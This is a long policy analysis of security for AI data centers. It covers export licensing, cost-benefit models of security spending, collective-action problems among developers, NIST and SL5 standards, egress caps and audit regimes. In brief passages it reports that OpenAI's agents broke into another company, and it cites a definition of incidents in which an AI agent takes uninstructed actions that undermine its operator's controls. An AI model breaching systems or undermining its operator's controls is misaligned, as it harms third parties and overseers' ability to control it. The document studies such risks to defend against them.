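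She also expects investors, customers and job applicants to "flock" to secure data centers once regulation separates them from the others. That seems optimistic, because customers would first need a reliable way to tell which data centers are secure, and many might still prefer a cheaper or faster service. Governments would have to rely heavily on fines and conditions, at least at first.

The case against these requirements is mostly about delay. Before July 2026, American companies building in the UAE needed licences that could take months and often ran late. A few months' delay is expensive for an operator with billions of dollars tied up in an unfinished building. Industry and allied governments protested against the AI Diffusion Rule before the administration abandoned it. Supporters of faster building can also argue that the United States gains little from perfectly secure data centers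 if its rivals build more data centers sooner.

Strict domestic security rules might make AI models less secure by pushing developers from reasonably secure sites at home to more exposed ones overseas. IAPS already expects many AI data centers to be built outside the West because of limits on energy and permitting, and it thinks they will be especially vulnerable there.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. IAPS says energy and permits are driving construction abroad, and it recommends an AI data center security standard that governments could use in procurement and export rules. The licensing delays also came from approving transactions case by case, which is about the slowest way to impose a condition. Companies had to negotiate individually and couldn't design a building to satisfy terms they hadn't seen. The 2024 programme was meant to avoid these problems.

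A government can also reward security with faster permits or grid connections. An operator that commits to a published security standard could move up the queue, and the few months saved might be worth more than the controls cost. The 2025 order on permitting already promises faster approval to large projects, so a government could attach a security condition to that existing benefit. The condition would have to come early in a project because, according to IAPS, building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later.

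The risk that security rules will drive companies abroad depends partly on US exemptions from export licensing. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but it exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, subject to reporting by the supplier. Eight American companies can also ship chips to their own facilities in the UAE without a licence. If Congress imposed strict security rules on data centers at home and left these exemptions unchanged, an American developer could avoid the rules by building in Malaysia or Abu Dhabi. BIS could remove that advantage by limiting the exemptions to chips sent to data centers with the same protection as required at home.

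## Why gaps open between the three approaches

Gaps between technical controls, company policy and government action often open because each party acts reasonably given its own interests and what it knows. A developer that builds abroad to escape a costly security rule may be making a sensible business decision, and so may an operator that delays a firmware update to keep its machines running. Five causes account for most gaps: losses that fall on others, competition, divided control of the facility, unequal information, and different timescales.

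### Losses that fall on others

When a thief copies a model's weights from a data center, the developer may lose customers to whoever runs the copy, but other people can lose much more. *AI Security Priorities* warns that the theft could erase years of a country's technological lead, and that the thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that thieves escape the legal and commercial pressures that push developers to release models safely. If someone uses the copy in a cyberattack, the victims will rarely be able to recover their losses from the developer.

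Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published the standard model of how much a company should spend on security in 2002. The company chooses its spending, z, to maximise

(v − S(z))L − z

Here v is the chance of a breach without the spending, S(z) is the chance with it, and L is the loss if a breach happens. The first part of the formula is the expected loss that the spending prevents, from which the company subtracts what it spent. The company should stop spending when another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected loss.

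The best level of spending depends heavily on whose loss is used for L, as an example with invented figures shows. All amounts are in millions of dollars. Let v be 0.4 and let S(z) = v/(1 + 0.1z), so each further million lowers S by less than the one before. The best spending is then z = 10(√(0.1vL) − 1). Suppose a theft costs the operator 100 because it loses the developer as a tenant, costs the developer 1,000, and costs society as a whole 10,000.

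| Whose loss counts | Loss, L | Best spending, z | Remaining chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 100 | 10 | 20% |
| Developer | 1,000 | 53 | 6.3% |
| Society | 10,000 | 190 | 2% |

When the developer has spent $53 million, another $1 million would lower the chance of a breach by about a tenth of a percentage point. That reduction is worth $1 million to the developer and $10 million to society, so the developer stops there. Spending $190 million instead would leave the developer about $94 million worse off, even after counting its smaller expected losses, while everyone else would gain about $389 million.

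The operator has even less reason to spend, because it bears neither the developer's losses nor the rest of society's. In a rented building, the company with the smallest stake may control the doors and the management network. A contract that makes the operator liable for the developer's losses would raise the operator's total loss to 1,100 and its best spending from 10 to 56, but it wouldn't cover the rest of society's loss.

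A government can add a fine to the company's loss from a breach, but only a large fine would change its spending much. In this example, a $1 million fine, the most California can impose for a violation of its law, would raise the developer's best spending by about $32,000. A $600 million fine, the EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in revenue, would raise the best spending to $70 million and cut the remaining risk to 5 percent. Both figures assume that the developer expects the full fine after every breach. In practice, a company could comply with either law, suffer a breach anyway and pay no fine.

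Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two types of breach function they studied, the best spending never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss, vL. In 2015 Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and Zhou extended the model to losses that fall on others and showed that counting these losses raises the best spending by at most 37 percent of the expected external loss. In the example that limit is about $1.3 billion, while the actual increase is $137 million, so the rule is of little use for setting a budget. *Investing in Cybersecurity*, which summarises the 2015 work, also notes that other researchers have found breach functions for which the 37 percent rule fails.

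The model leaves out much that matters in a data center. *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015) lists the model's main simplifications: the company decides only once, cares only about money, is indifferent to risk, and ignores both information about attacks and how one firm's security affects another. Later researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. For instance, *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) allows for attacks that come in bursts.

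The attacker in Gordon and Loeb's model also doesn't respond to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker who chooses how much to invest. Against this attacker, the spending level from the original model is often too low, and the defender's best choice may be to spend as much as the entire potential loss. The best choice can also jump from spending heavily to spending nothing as the system's initial vulnerability changes.

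Such jumps seem likely at the top of RAND's scale, where half a shielded room gives very little protection. Suppose protection against a state costs $500 million, cuts the chance of a breach from 40 to 5 percent, and does nothing if the company buys only part of it. Society would save $3.5 billion in expected losses, but the developer in the example would save only $350 million, which is less than the protection costs. The developer would therefore buy none of it, rather than spending somewhat too little as in the table.

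Nobody can put reliable numbers into these formulas for a real AI data center. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no one had publicly documented a confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the chance or cost of a theft.

Direct evidence of underspending is also more limited than the theory. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* says companies strongly tend to underinvest, but its survey tested what makes them invest, not whether they invest enough. One significant driver was treating cybersecurity as an important part of the controls behind financial reporting. That is mildly encouraging for company policy, since it suggests that firms fund security more readily when it is part of something their executives are already accountable for.

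Governments have acted on this reasoning in other industries. The RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines American security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors, hospitals and other sectors. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and a plant's owner would not bear most of the harm from a release. The comparison with AI is imperfect because, as the report acknowledges, there is little precedent for a private AI company's security failure causing serious harm to society.

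### Competition between developers

A developer willing to spend more on security may hesitate because its rivals won't. For example, if only one developer adopted the SL5 draft's limits on transfers between enclaves, it might be unable to train one model across several sites, while a rival with fast links between its data centers still could.

Suppose two developers must each choose between basic and strong security. Strong security costs 100, including the delay, and reduces the developer's own expected losses by 60. It also reduces the rival's by 60, because a thief who stole either model could compete with both companies. If only one developer adopts strong security, it loses 30 in business to the other. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with both choosing basic security.

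| | B chooses basic | B chooses strong |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses basic** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +90, B: −70 |
| **A chooses strong** | A: −70, B: +90 | A: +20, B: +20 |

If B chooses basic security, A gets 0 by also choosing basic and loses 70 by choosing strong. If B chooses strong, A gets 90 by choosing basic and 20 by choosing strong. A therefore does better with basic security whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose basic and get 0, although each would get 20 if both chose strong. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that binds both companies solves it. If a rule binds only A, A loses 70 and B gets 90, which helps to explain why developers worry about rules that apply in only one country.

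The dilemma arises only if the developer's own savings are smaller than the cost plus the business it would lose by going first, and the savings to both companies together exceed the cost to one. If strong security saved its owner more than 130, each developer would buy it without any rule. The dilemma would also disappear if customers preferred the more secure company and could tell which one it was. Winning 50 of new business instead of losing 30 would be enough.

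Developers describe their own situation similarly. Google DeepMind (2025) called security "a collective-action problem", because one company's protection is worth much less to society if others don't match it. Anthropic uses the same phrase to explain why it recommends roughly SL4 security to the industry for some future models but won't commit to it alone. It adds that developers bound by a credible industry-wide regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. Such a regime could therefore reduce both the number of attackers each company has to plan for and the disadvantage of going first.

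Competition also affects how a company decides whether its security is adequate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lets the company accept security below the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for example because it matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. This test is reasonable when the others are well protected, but if every developer used it, all of them could stay at the same low level and still pass.

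Williams and Freund report that Anthropic has committed to matching competitors' mitigations if they are more effective and it can implement them at similar cost. One careful company could then raise the standard for others, but probably only with inexpensive measures, because the most demanding controls are the least likely to meet the cost condition.

Companies have an interest in saying that they can't act alone, so their statements deserve some scepticism. Mitch and colleagues cite former employees of AI companies who described a lax approach to safety and security, driven by a desire not to slow down. Their accounts support the competition argument, but former employees who speak out may not be typical, and the RAND researchers interviewed relatively few people then working at AI companies.

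In August 2026, however, OpenAI stopped part of its work on Astra and accepted expensive monitoring without waiting for rivals. Its own agents had broken into another company weeks earlier, which made it unusually clear how weak controls could hurt OpenAI itself. Competition seems to discourage companies more from preparing for a possible attack than from responding to one that has happened.

### Divided control of the facility

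Even if everyone involved wants strong security, there may be no single company that can provide it. Customers, model owners and operators face what Guo and Tomlinson call a "Trust Dilemma", because each has something to protect from the others.

Protecting one party often means hiding something from another. Confidential computing stops the operator from reading a developer's weights, but it can also hide a malicious tenant's program from the operator. If the operator insists on inspecting everything, the developer has to trust the operator's staff again. Commercial pressure makes this worse because operators may divide one accelerator among several tenants to keep it busy, so more strangers share the same equipment.

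Guo and Tomlinson list malicious power and heat attacks among the dangers of shared facilities. Suppose a tenant runs jobs that repeatedly swing thousands of chips between full load and idle to strain the power supply. The tenant's requests look valid at the gateway. The electrical team sees the surges but not which program causes them, and another developer in the building sees only that its training run keeps crashing. Someone has to combine these observations, but the contract may not assign that job to anyone. Published guidance is similarly divided, with NIST covering computing equipment in one project and power and cooling in another.

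Divided control also weakens each company's reason to spend on security. If a thief can enter through either the developer's software or the operator's management network, with an independent 10 percent chance of success by each route, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. If the developer spends enough to cut the chance of success through its software tenfold, to 1 percent, the total falls by less than half, to about 11 percent. Further spending on software can't bring the total below 10 percent.

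One company could own the chips, the building and the model, which would remove some of these boundaries. Google comes close, since it designs TPUs, runs data centers and trains models. But its security, electrical and research teams still have different managers and budgets, and it still relies on outside suppliers. Its chief executive can at least settle a dispute between two teams, while a separate developer and operator may have to renegotiate a contract.

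### Unequal information

The people who choose the defenses often know the least about the attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence. Governments know more about foreign agencies but usually can't see which computing jobs in a private data center can reach the internet, or which alerts a company has dismissed.

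OpenAI's response to a 2023 breach shows how a gap can open between company policy and government action. According to IAPS, the breach was significant, but the company chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no connection to a foreign government. That judgement may have been right. But an intelligence agency might have had information that confirmed or contradicted it, and the agency couldn't check that information against a breach it didn't know about.

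In the Gordon-Loeb example, suppose the developer thinks the chance of a breach without security spending is 10 percent when it is 40 percent. It will spend about $22 million instead of $53 million, and it will believe the remaining risk is 3.2 percent when it is 12.6 percent. The developer is acting in its own interest and applying the formula correctly, so telling it about the attackers would correct the error much more directly than a larger fine.

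Companies also withhold information from one another. For example, chip makers may keep their designs secret from the operators who have to shield the chips. Customers, insurers and investors know even less. If they can't tell a well-protected data center from a poorly protected one, they won't pay extra for the better one, and owners lose a commercial reason to improve security.

Governments and companies both need some of this secrecy. An agency that explained how it knows about a hacking group might lose its source. The difficulty is getting enough information to the people who can act on it without giving it to everyone else. Better information wouldn't close the gap entirely, since IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems.

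### Buildings take years and policies take weeks

A company can rewrite a policy in less time than it takes to pour the concrete for a data center. The table compares some of these timescales.

| Change | Time |
|---|---|
| New security features in an accelerator | Years, and the buyer must influence the chip maker while it is still designing the architecture |
| An option to reach SL5 | By 2028 or 2029, with preparation starting in early 2026 |
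| Activating SL5 once that option exists | Within six months |
| Anthropic's policy | Five versions in 134 days, from February to July 2026 |
| Biden's order on federal sites for AI data centers | Revoked after about six months |
| Federal cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants | No review or update for more than a decade |

The figures for SL5 come from Thiergart and colleagues, whose Task Force wants developers to be able to choose SL5 later without committing to it now. A developer would arrange suitable buildings, chips and staff over several years, then have six months to put the full protection into operation. The preparation would start early because construction can't keep up with every change of policy, but someone would have to pay for expensive equipment before any rule required it.

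Uncertainty about future rules makes it harder to justify paying for security in advance. Suppose shielding costs $100 million if it is part of the original design and $300 million if it is added later. Comparing only these two costs, the operator should include it now if it sees more than a one-in-three chance of needing it. If policies change every few weeks and a new president can revoke the last one's orders, the operator may reasonably put the chance lower. A moderate requirement that everyone expects to last could therefore lead to more shielding than a strict one that might be gone next year.

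Companies may also delay security spending when they expect new technology. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon-Loeb model over several periods and finds that the prospect of a technological shift can lower the optimal level of spending. An operator that expects the next generation of accelerators to protect their own memory has less reason to buy a costly workaround for the current one, even though the current machines may hold valuable model weights for years.

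Thiergart and colleagues chose their schedule partly because AI is advancing so fast. They cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, so the protection could become available only as the models that need it arrive, or slightly later. Six months is also long compared with the single night on which OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached its Critical threshold.

Government rules can also go too long without revision. Mitch and colleagues cite an independent review which found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in over ten years, and some owners thought it no longer applied to them. Congress then let the legal authority for the chemical security programme expire in 2023, so the government could no longer enforce it. A similar programme for AI data centers would be both out of date and unreliable.

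### How far a developer's own interest goes

The main argument against this account is that developers already have strong reasons to protect their weights. A leading model is among its owner's most valuable assets, and a theft could damage the owner's reputation and sales. Mitch and colleagues make this case before questioning whether market incentives are enough. They note that several leading companies have published security commitments without being legally required to, and that many have the money and expertise to carry them out.

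The argument is fairly strong for theft by criminals. A gang that steals weights may demand a ransom or sell copies to competitors, and the developer would feel the loss quickly. The Gordon-Loeb example also shows that a company may spend a good deal on security even if it bears only part of society's loss. If the developer's own loss were 5,000 instead of 1,000, half of the total, it would spend about $131 million and leave a risk of 2.8 percent, close to the 2 percent that would be best for society.

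Developers have less commercial reason to guard against a foreign agency that wants a model for its own research. The agency may never sell a competing service, and the developer may never learn of the theft, so the developer could keep all its customers. The model also loses commercial value to the developer when a better one replaces it, perhaps within months, but an unrestricted copy can remain dangerous for longer. These are the cases in which society's loss is most likely to far exceed the developer's, and they also require the most expensive defences.

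Even a developer that weighed society's losses as heavily as its own would depend on other people. It could pay an operator to vet its technicians, but it couldn't manage them directly. It couldn't order an intelligence agency to share its intelligence, and however much it spent, it couldn't add new security features to an accelerator that has already left the factory.

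## Shared standards as the first connection

A developer that relies on other companies for its building and chips can ask them all to meet the same written security standard. In the standard, engineers describe each control precisely enough to be tested. A company can adopt the control in its own rules and supplier contracts, and a government can cite it in a law, export licence or purchase contract. Everyone involved can then use a term such as "isolated management network" to mean the same thing.

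Governments already use ordinary security standards in this way. NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, doesn't bind private companies by itself, but federal acquisition rules and the FedRAMP cloud programme require contractors to implement it, according to Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The law firm thinks NIST's guidance on AI data centers could become compulsory in the same way once it is final. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says the Pentagon has often made NIST's cybersecurity standards mandatory. The firm expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance when it writes a new AI security requirement. Law firms have a commercial interest in warning clients about future rules, but SP 800-53 is a solid precedent for these predictions.

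IAPS argues that a standard would also let companies credibly show investors, insurers and customers how well they protect a facility. That would give owners some of the commercial reward for security that they now lack, provided that someone trustworthy checks their claims.

### Where existing standards fall short

Lee recommended that operators implement the standards that already exist. In February 2026 a think tank examined how well those standards fit an AI data center. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) surveyed widely used documents, including:

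- NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which organises a company's security work as a whole
- SP 800-53, and SP 800-171 for contractors that hold sensitive government information
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework
- ISO 27001 and SOC 2
- the control matrices of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group

The analysis applied the standards to a simple case, a data center with one owner and one tenant that trains frontier models. It concluded that the most commonly used standards were not designed for AI training, although many of their controls still apply.

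One mismatch concerns traffic inspection. Operators of ordinary data centers focus their defences on data entering or leaving, and divide the internal network into segments with checkpoints between them. In a training cluster, huge volumes of data pass directly between accelerators over a network that has no points where an operator could inspect traffic or enforce a rule. SP 800-53 calls for organisations to monitor communications at the system's outer boundary and at important internal ones. An operator could do this at the edge of the cluster and still be unable to see the traffic among its tens of thousands of chips.

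Management networks are a second weak point. They reach every machine, so one break-in can spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation wants operators to classify the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive category. Operators would isolate it, restrict the paths to the servers' control processors, and vet firmware suppliers.

Existing standards also give too little guidance on checkpoints, the snapshots of a model that developers save during training. Developers need them to restart a long run after a failure, but each one is a portable copy of the model. A backup team that follows ordinary good practice might keep several copies in different places, while the people guarding the weights want fewer copies in fewer places.

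Responding to an attack is also harder. Standard advice is to isolate an infected machine, which costs little for an office laptop. Shutting down a cluster of 100,000 accelerators for one day would waste $4.8 million of computing time, assuming $2 per accelerator per hour. A security team that is unsure whether an alarm is real may therefore hesitate, so it needs a plan that specifies who can shut down the cluster.

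Such plans need agreed names for the events they cover, and the foundation found no common vocabulary for the theft of weights, tampering with checkpoints or sabotage of a training run. Later, on 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA defined a related term, "SI control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. SI stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. The definition leaves out actions that an attacker instructed, so it doesn't cover a foreign agency that steals a model. NIST also plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one part would deal with cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems. That part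 would be a natural place to define the missing terms.

The foundation chose an easy case, a facility where no outside customers share the chips and there is no landlord whose staff the developer distrusts. Most commercial data centers presumably have the same gaps and others. The analysis compares documents with the way training clusters work, so it doesn't show how often certified facilities suffer breaches or whether closing the gaps would prevent them.

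The foundation writes that, for now, developers and operators must either treat an AI facility like a traditional data center or improvise their own controls. Improvised controls may be good, but customers can't easily compare one set with another, and governments can't cite them.

### How an overlay works

The foundation's remedy is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of controls. The catalogue groups controls into families such as access control and personnel security. Each control has a number, a requirement and an explanatory discussion, and many have blanks for the organisation to fill in. NIST also publishes three baselines, which select controls for systems where a failure would cause low, moderate or high harm.

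An overlay adapts those choices to one kind of system. It can fill in a blank, change the wording, add guidance or add a control that the baseline omits. NIST (2026) also describes overlays as a way for a community to agree on a starting set of controls for particular circumstances.

One NIST control requires an organisation to install entrances with two sets of interlocking doors at locations it chooses. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, an overlay on the NIST controls, specifies every entrance and exit of the zones that hold protected information. An inspector can check compliance by walking around the building.

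Other controls have to be interpreted more broadly. The SL5 draft treats poisoned training data as malicious code, which brings it under a control written for viruses and similar threats. That makes someone responsible for scanning the data and handling alerts, but it doesn't provide a working scanner. The rules for constructing a shielded building have no direct equivalent in SP 800-53, so the draft puts them in a separate section based on the standards for US intelligence facilities.

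Thiergart and colleagues chose an overlay partly because many high-security organisations already use NIST's controls and would only need to learn what is different. But an overlay is incomplete by itself, so a developer that implemented every control in the present draft would still lack most of the ordinary ones. The full version of the SL5 standard is meant to build on Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

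### The efforts under way

Two of the main efforts are the SL5 draft and NIST's SP 800-239, the analysis by Guo and Tomlinson. NIST is also writing a series of overlays for AI systems and records its progress in *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. In Europe, the standards body ETSI has published a specification, TS 104 033, which Help Net Security describes in *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026).

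| Document | What it covers | Main limits | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-239 | Computing, data storage, access and management | Gives analysis and advice; leaves the building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff to other work | Draft of 27 July; comments closed on 25 September |
| NIST's AI overlays | Organisations that use predictive, generative or agentic AI, and AI developers | Assume that a failure would do moderate harm | Outline of one volume, January 2026 |
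| SL5 draft | Buildings, networks, chips, staff and suppliers | Includes only measures with long lead times; leaves several values open | Version 0.1, first issued in March 2026 |
| ETSI TS 104 033 | Computing platforms that host AI | Concentrates on the platform, not the building or staff | Published by early June 2026 |

Guo and Tomlinson's draft is an early step towards a standard. For scientific supercomputers, NIST first published an analysis of threats and then an overlay of controls. The draft is a similar threat analysis for AI, and Guo and Tomlinson expect it to lead to security guidelines for the computing environment. NIST appears not to have issued a newer version since the comment period closed. One author works in NIST's Computer Security Division and the other in its AI centre. IAPS had recommended these two groups for the job, but also wanted the Pentagon and the NSA to take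 part.

Wiley Rein notes that the draft describes security as a responsibility shared among operators, tenants and model owners, but emphasizes operators more when it discusses measures. Future guidelines would need to state the developer's duties just as clearly. Otherwise an operator could meet every requirement while the developer left copies of the weights on laptops.

The AI overlays are furthest from meeting the needs of a large training facility. The January outline covers predictive AI, and its two examples are a system that forecasts when machinery will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. NIST assumes organisations have already implemented its moderate baseline, though it has said it will reconsider that assumption. The Foundation for American Innovation would start from the high baseline. NIST plans to cover security controls for AI developers, the subject most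 relevant to the theft of weights, in the fourth of five volumes.

The project is also running late. NIST first hoped to publish a draft overlay in early fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it moved the target to the fiscal year's third quarter, April to June. At the start of December 2026, the project's page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST renamed the project in October, after an executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". It plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

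The SL5 draft aims for much stronger security than the others, but the Task Force cannot require anyone to follow it. Its acknowledged contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, which suggests that the people who would have to implement the rules have at least discussed them. The draft states that being listed doesn't imply full endorsement. The Task Force seems to have updated the text in June 2026 without changing the version number.

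ETSI's specification somewhat weakens Guo and Tomlinson's July claim that AI data center security lacks established standards. It forbids remote access to root accounts, which have complete control of a machine, and calls for isolation between users who share an accelerator. It also includes a bill of materials for models, a verifiable record of how a developer built and trained each one. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity without spelling out the controls. Publication by ETSI doesn't make a specification law, but a regulator could use one like this to help decide what is adequate for the computing platform.

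### The egress limit at three levels

The limit on outgoing data, SC-7(10) in NIST's catalogue, is an example of a published control that needs much more work before anyone can rely on it. The control requires an organisation to prevent the unauthorised removal of information and to test for it, but lets the organisation choose how often to test.

The current drafts interpret SC-7(10) very differently. NIST's outline focuses mainly on deployed models that reveal private data or details of themselves through their answers. It suggests that the impact may be lower during training, where ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent a leak. Thiergart and colleagues treat training as one of the activities that most need protection, and they interpret the control as a hardware-enforced cap on bandwidth. Guo and Tomlinson mention only that some high-security facilities can limit the speed of their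 gateways. A contract that required only "SC-7(10)" could therefore lead one company to review chatbot answers and another to put a physical limit on every cable.

Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation choose how fast data may leave the enclave, the minimum time a theft must take and how often to test. An inspector could measure how fast data leaves but would have no figure in the standard to compare it with.

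The following figures are an invented illustration of how to fill in those blanks. Suppose the standard requires that copying a usable version of the model must take at least 365 days. The model has 1 trillion parameters, and a thief would accept a rough copy at 4 bits each, which takes up 500 gigabytes. The cap, C, is the size of the smallest useful copy, S, divided by the required time, T:

C = S / T = 4,000,000,000,000 bits / 31,536,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bits a second

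This cap has to apply to all outbound connections combined. If four enclaves each held the model and could each send 127,000 bits a second, a thief could take a different quarter of the model from each and finish in about three months. So each of the four should be limited to about 32,000 bits a second.

To test the limit, specialists take control of computers inside the enclaves and spend 24 hours trying to send out random data, which can't be compressed to get more through. They try every route they can find, including the management network, and also try to raise the limit from inside. At the permitted speed, about 1.4 gigabytes should arrive outside, and the facility fails if more does. The testers may miss a hidden route, so passing doesn't prove the facility is safe, but other testers can repeat the measurement.

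**The company rule.** OpenAI already states that it restricts egress by default. A full rule also needs to settle who chooses the number and who can make exceptions. In this illustration:

- The chief security officer sets the 365 days. Engineers recalculate the cap whenever the company trains a new model or learns that a smaller copy would still be useful.
- Researchers can request an exception but can't approve it. Two people must agree, under the same rule that the SL5 draft applies to operations on the weights.
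- Every exception has a maximum size and an end date. A thief who hid weights in an approved transfer of 50 gigabytes would get a tenth of the model at once and save more than 36 days.

If the developer rents the building, its contract should let the operator repair the device that enforces the cap but not change its setting. The contract should also require the operator to tell the developer before connecting any new cable to the protected area.

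**The government contract.** A possible clause, also invented, might read:

> The contractor shall ensure that copying a usable version of any covered model out of its protected areas takes at least 365 days, counting all outgoing connections together. The contractor shall test this every three months and after each change to the network, and shall notify the agency within 72 hours of any failed test.

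The clause's effect depends on how it defines "covered model". If the definition includes only copies on government systems, the contractor could keep the same weights behind a fast connection in a commercial building. If it includes every copy, a developer that sells the model to the public probably couldn't comply, because sending answers to its customers takes far more bandwidth than the clause allows. The agency could limit the clause to unreleased models and require other controls for models offered to the public.

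When the standard fills in the blanks, the engineer, the security officer and the contracting official all work from the same 365-day figure. Otherwise, a contractor could choose a cap of 100 gigabits a second, test it once every ten years and still claim to have filled in every blank.

### Ageing and paperwork

One objection to standards is that they can be out of date by the time they are finished. NIST is scheduled to complete its AI overlays in 2027, and by then developers may be using different chips, larger clusters and more autonomous agents. An outdated standard could require operators to spend money on the wrong protection.

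Writing requirements as outcomes helps a standard stay useful as compression improves. If it capped the outbound connection at 127,000 bits a second, the cap would become too weak as soon as someone found a way to shrink the model by half. A requirement that copying the model out take at least 365 days would still make sense, and engineers would halve the cap to meet it. But someone has to judge how small a useful copy could be. The developer has a reason to choose a large figure, because it permits a faster connection, so the standard should also specify how to make the estimate.

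Flexible wording can also leave an inspector with little to check. In its January outline, NIST fills in the blank for how often to scan for vulnerabilities with three answers: when the system goes into use, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals set by the organisation. An inspector can check the first two, but the third still lets the organisation decide how often to scan.

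IAPS proposes developing the standard in phases, starting with current best practice and working up to protection against sophisticated state attackers. Governments would then have a standard to cite soon, before experts settle their disagreements about SL5. The SL5 Task Force instead starts with the highest level, beginning with the measures that take longest to arrange.

A first phase limited to current practice could leave the country with many data centers that operators can't upgrade later, and IAPS itself says some protections have to be in place from the start. But starting with the highest security level gives little help to an operator that still has weak passwords on its management network. The first phase could combine the two approaches by requiring good everyday security immediately and asking developers to leave room in new buildings for shielding and separate networks. That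 would cost more than a basic standard, but much less than building every facility to SL5.

Later editions can correct mistakes in the first, as when NIST released a revision of its catalogue, SP 800-53, in August 2025. A contract that cites a fixed edition goes out of date, but one that always cites the latest edition lets NIST change a company's obligations after the company has agreed a price. A reasonable compromise is to cite a particular edition and give the contractor a set period to adopt each new one, perhaps a year, with longer for requirements for concrete and chips.

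The other common complaint is that standards reward companies for producing documents. An operator can have an excellent written policy on data theft and still leave a cable unmonitored. Guo and Tomlinson observe that traditional audits examine a system at one moment, while AI facilities change constantly. They recommend designing facilities so that security checks can run continuously.

Better wording can reduce the paperwork problem by requiring test results instead of policies. For example, a standard could require the company to show how many gigabytes got out during a 24-hour test, rather than that it has an egress policy. But some important controls can't be tested this way. No one can measure whether a technician would accept a bribe or whether a supplier was honest about its subcontractors, so assessors will still have to depend largely on interviews and on records that the companies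 wrote themselves.

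## Audits, certification and enforcement

Even a precise security standard does little if nobody checks whether companies meet it, or if nothing happens to those that don't. A compliance regime therefore combines requirements with a body to administer them, checks, and consequences for failure. American chemical plants, hospitals, power companies and defence contractors already work under such regimes. Mitch and colleagues at RAND studied these regimes in 2025 to find out what might work for AI developers.

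### What RAND found in working regimes

The study combined case studies of US regimes with a review of published research and 17 interviews, held from January to March 2025 with people from the federal government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. The text gives the number of regimes as seven, but the overview table lists eight. The difference may be due to FedRAMP, the federal approval programme for cloud services, which is missing from a later comparison table.

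Mitch and colleagues found four elements in every regime: a lead body, requirements, verification and enforcement. The lead body can be a government agency, an industry group or a mixture of the two, and it needs legal powers, staff and technical expertise. Requirements set out what companies must protect and how well. Verification checks whether they do so, through audits, regular reports, automated scans or a company's own signed statement. Enforcement gives companies a reason to fix the problems found, because the lead body can fine them, withdraw a licence or contract, or publicise their failures. Companies tended to comply less under regimes that were weak in one of these elements.

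The study can't show which regime makes companies most secure, because there is too little public data on how well companies under each one resist attacks. For example, it can show that a regulator ran short of inspectors, but not how many breaches more inspectors would have prevented. Some federal officials were also reluctant to be interviewed during the change of administration, and few of the interviewees worked at an AI company at the time. Some features of the older regimes came from political bargains, so Mitch and colleagues warn against copying them as best practice.

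### Electricity, chemicals, health records and payment cards

The electricity industry relied on voluntary rules for decades. In 1965 a power failure in Ontario cut off more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The industry responded by creating the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC wrote reliability rules, but some power companies didn't fully follow them, and it had no legal power to enforce them. It asked Congress for that power. The Energy Policy Act of 2005, passed two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history, allowed NERC to penalise companies that broke the rules.

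Power companies already had shared rules when Congress acted, but AI developers have no comparable set of security rules. Model theft is also harder to notice than a blackout, because a foreign agency that copies a model will try to leave no trace. A government review in 2019 also found that NERC's cybersecurity standards for electricity, though legally binding, still left out some recommended practices.

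A regime can also lose its legal authority, as the programme for high-risk chemical plants did when Congress let it expire in 2023. The programme had 18 performance standards, and government inspectors had worked with each plant on a security plan suited to its site. A law with an early expiry date would give an AI data center's owner a reason to put off expensive work.

The regime for health records covers more than a million healthcare providers, insurers and related organisations. It kept its powers, but from 2010 to 2023 the number of investigators fell by 30 percent, at one point to 60, or about one for every 17,000 organisations. Complaints and breaches increased substantially over the same period.

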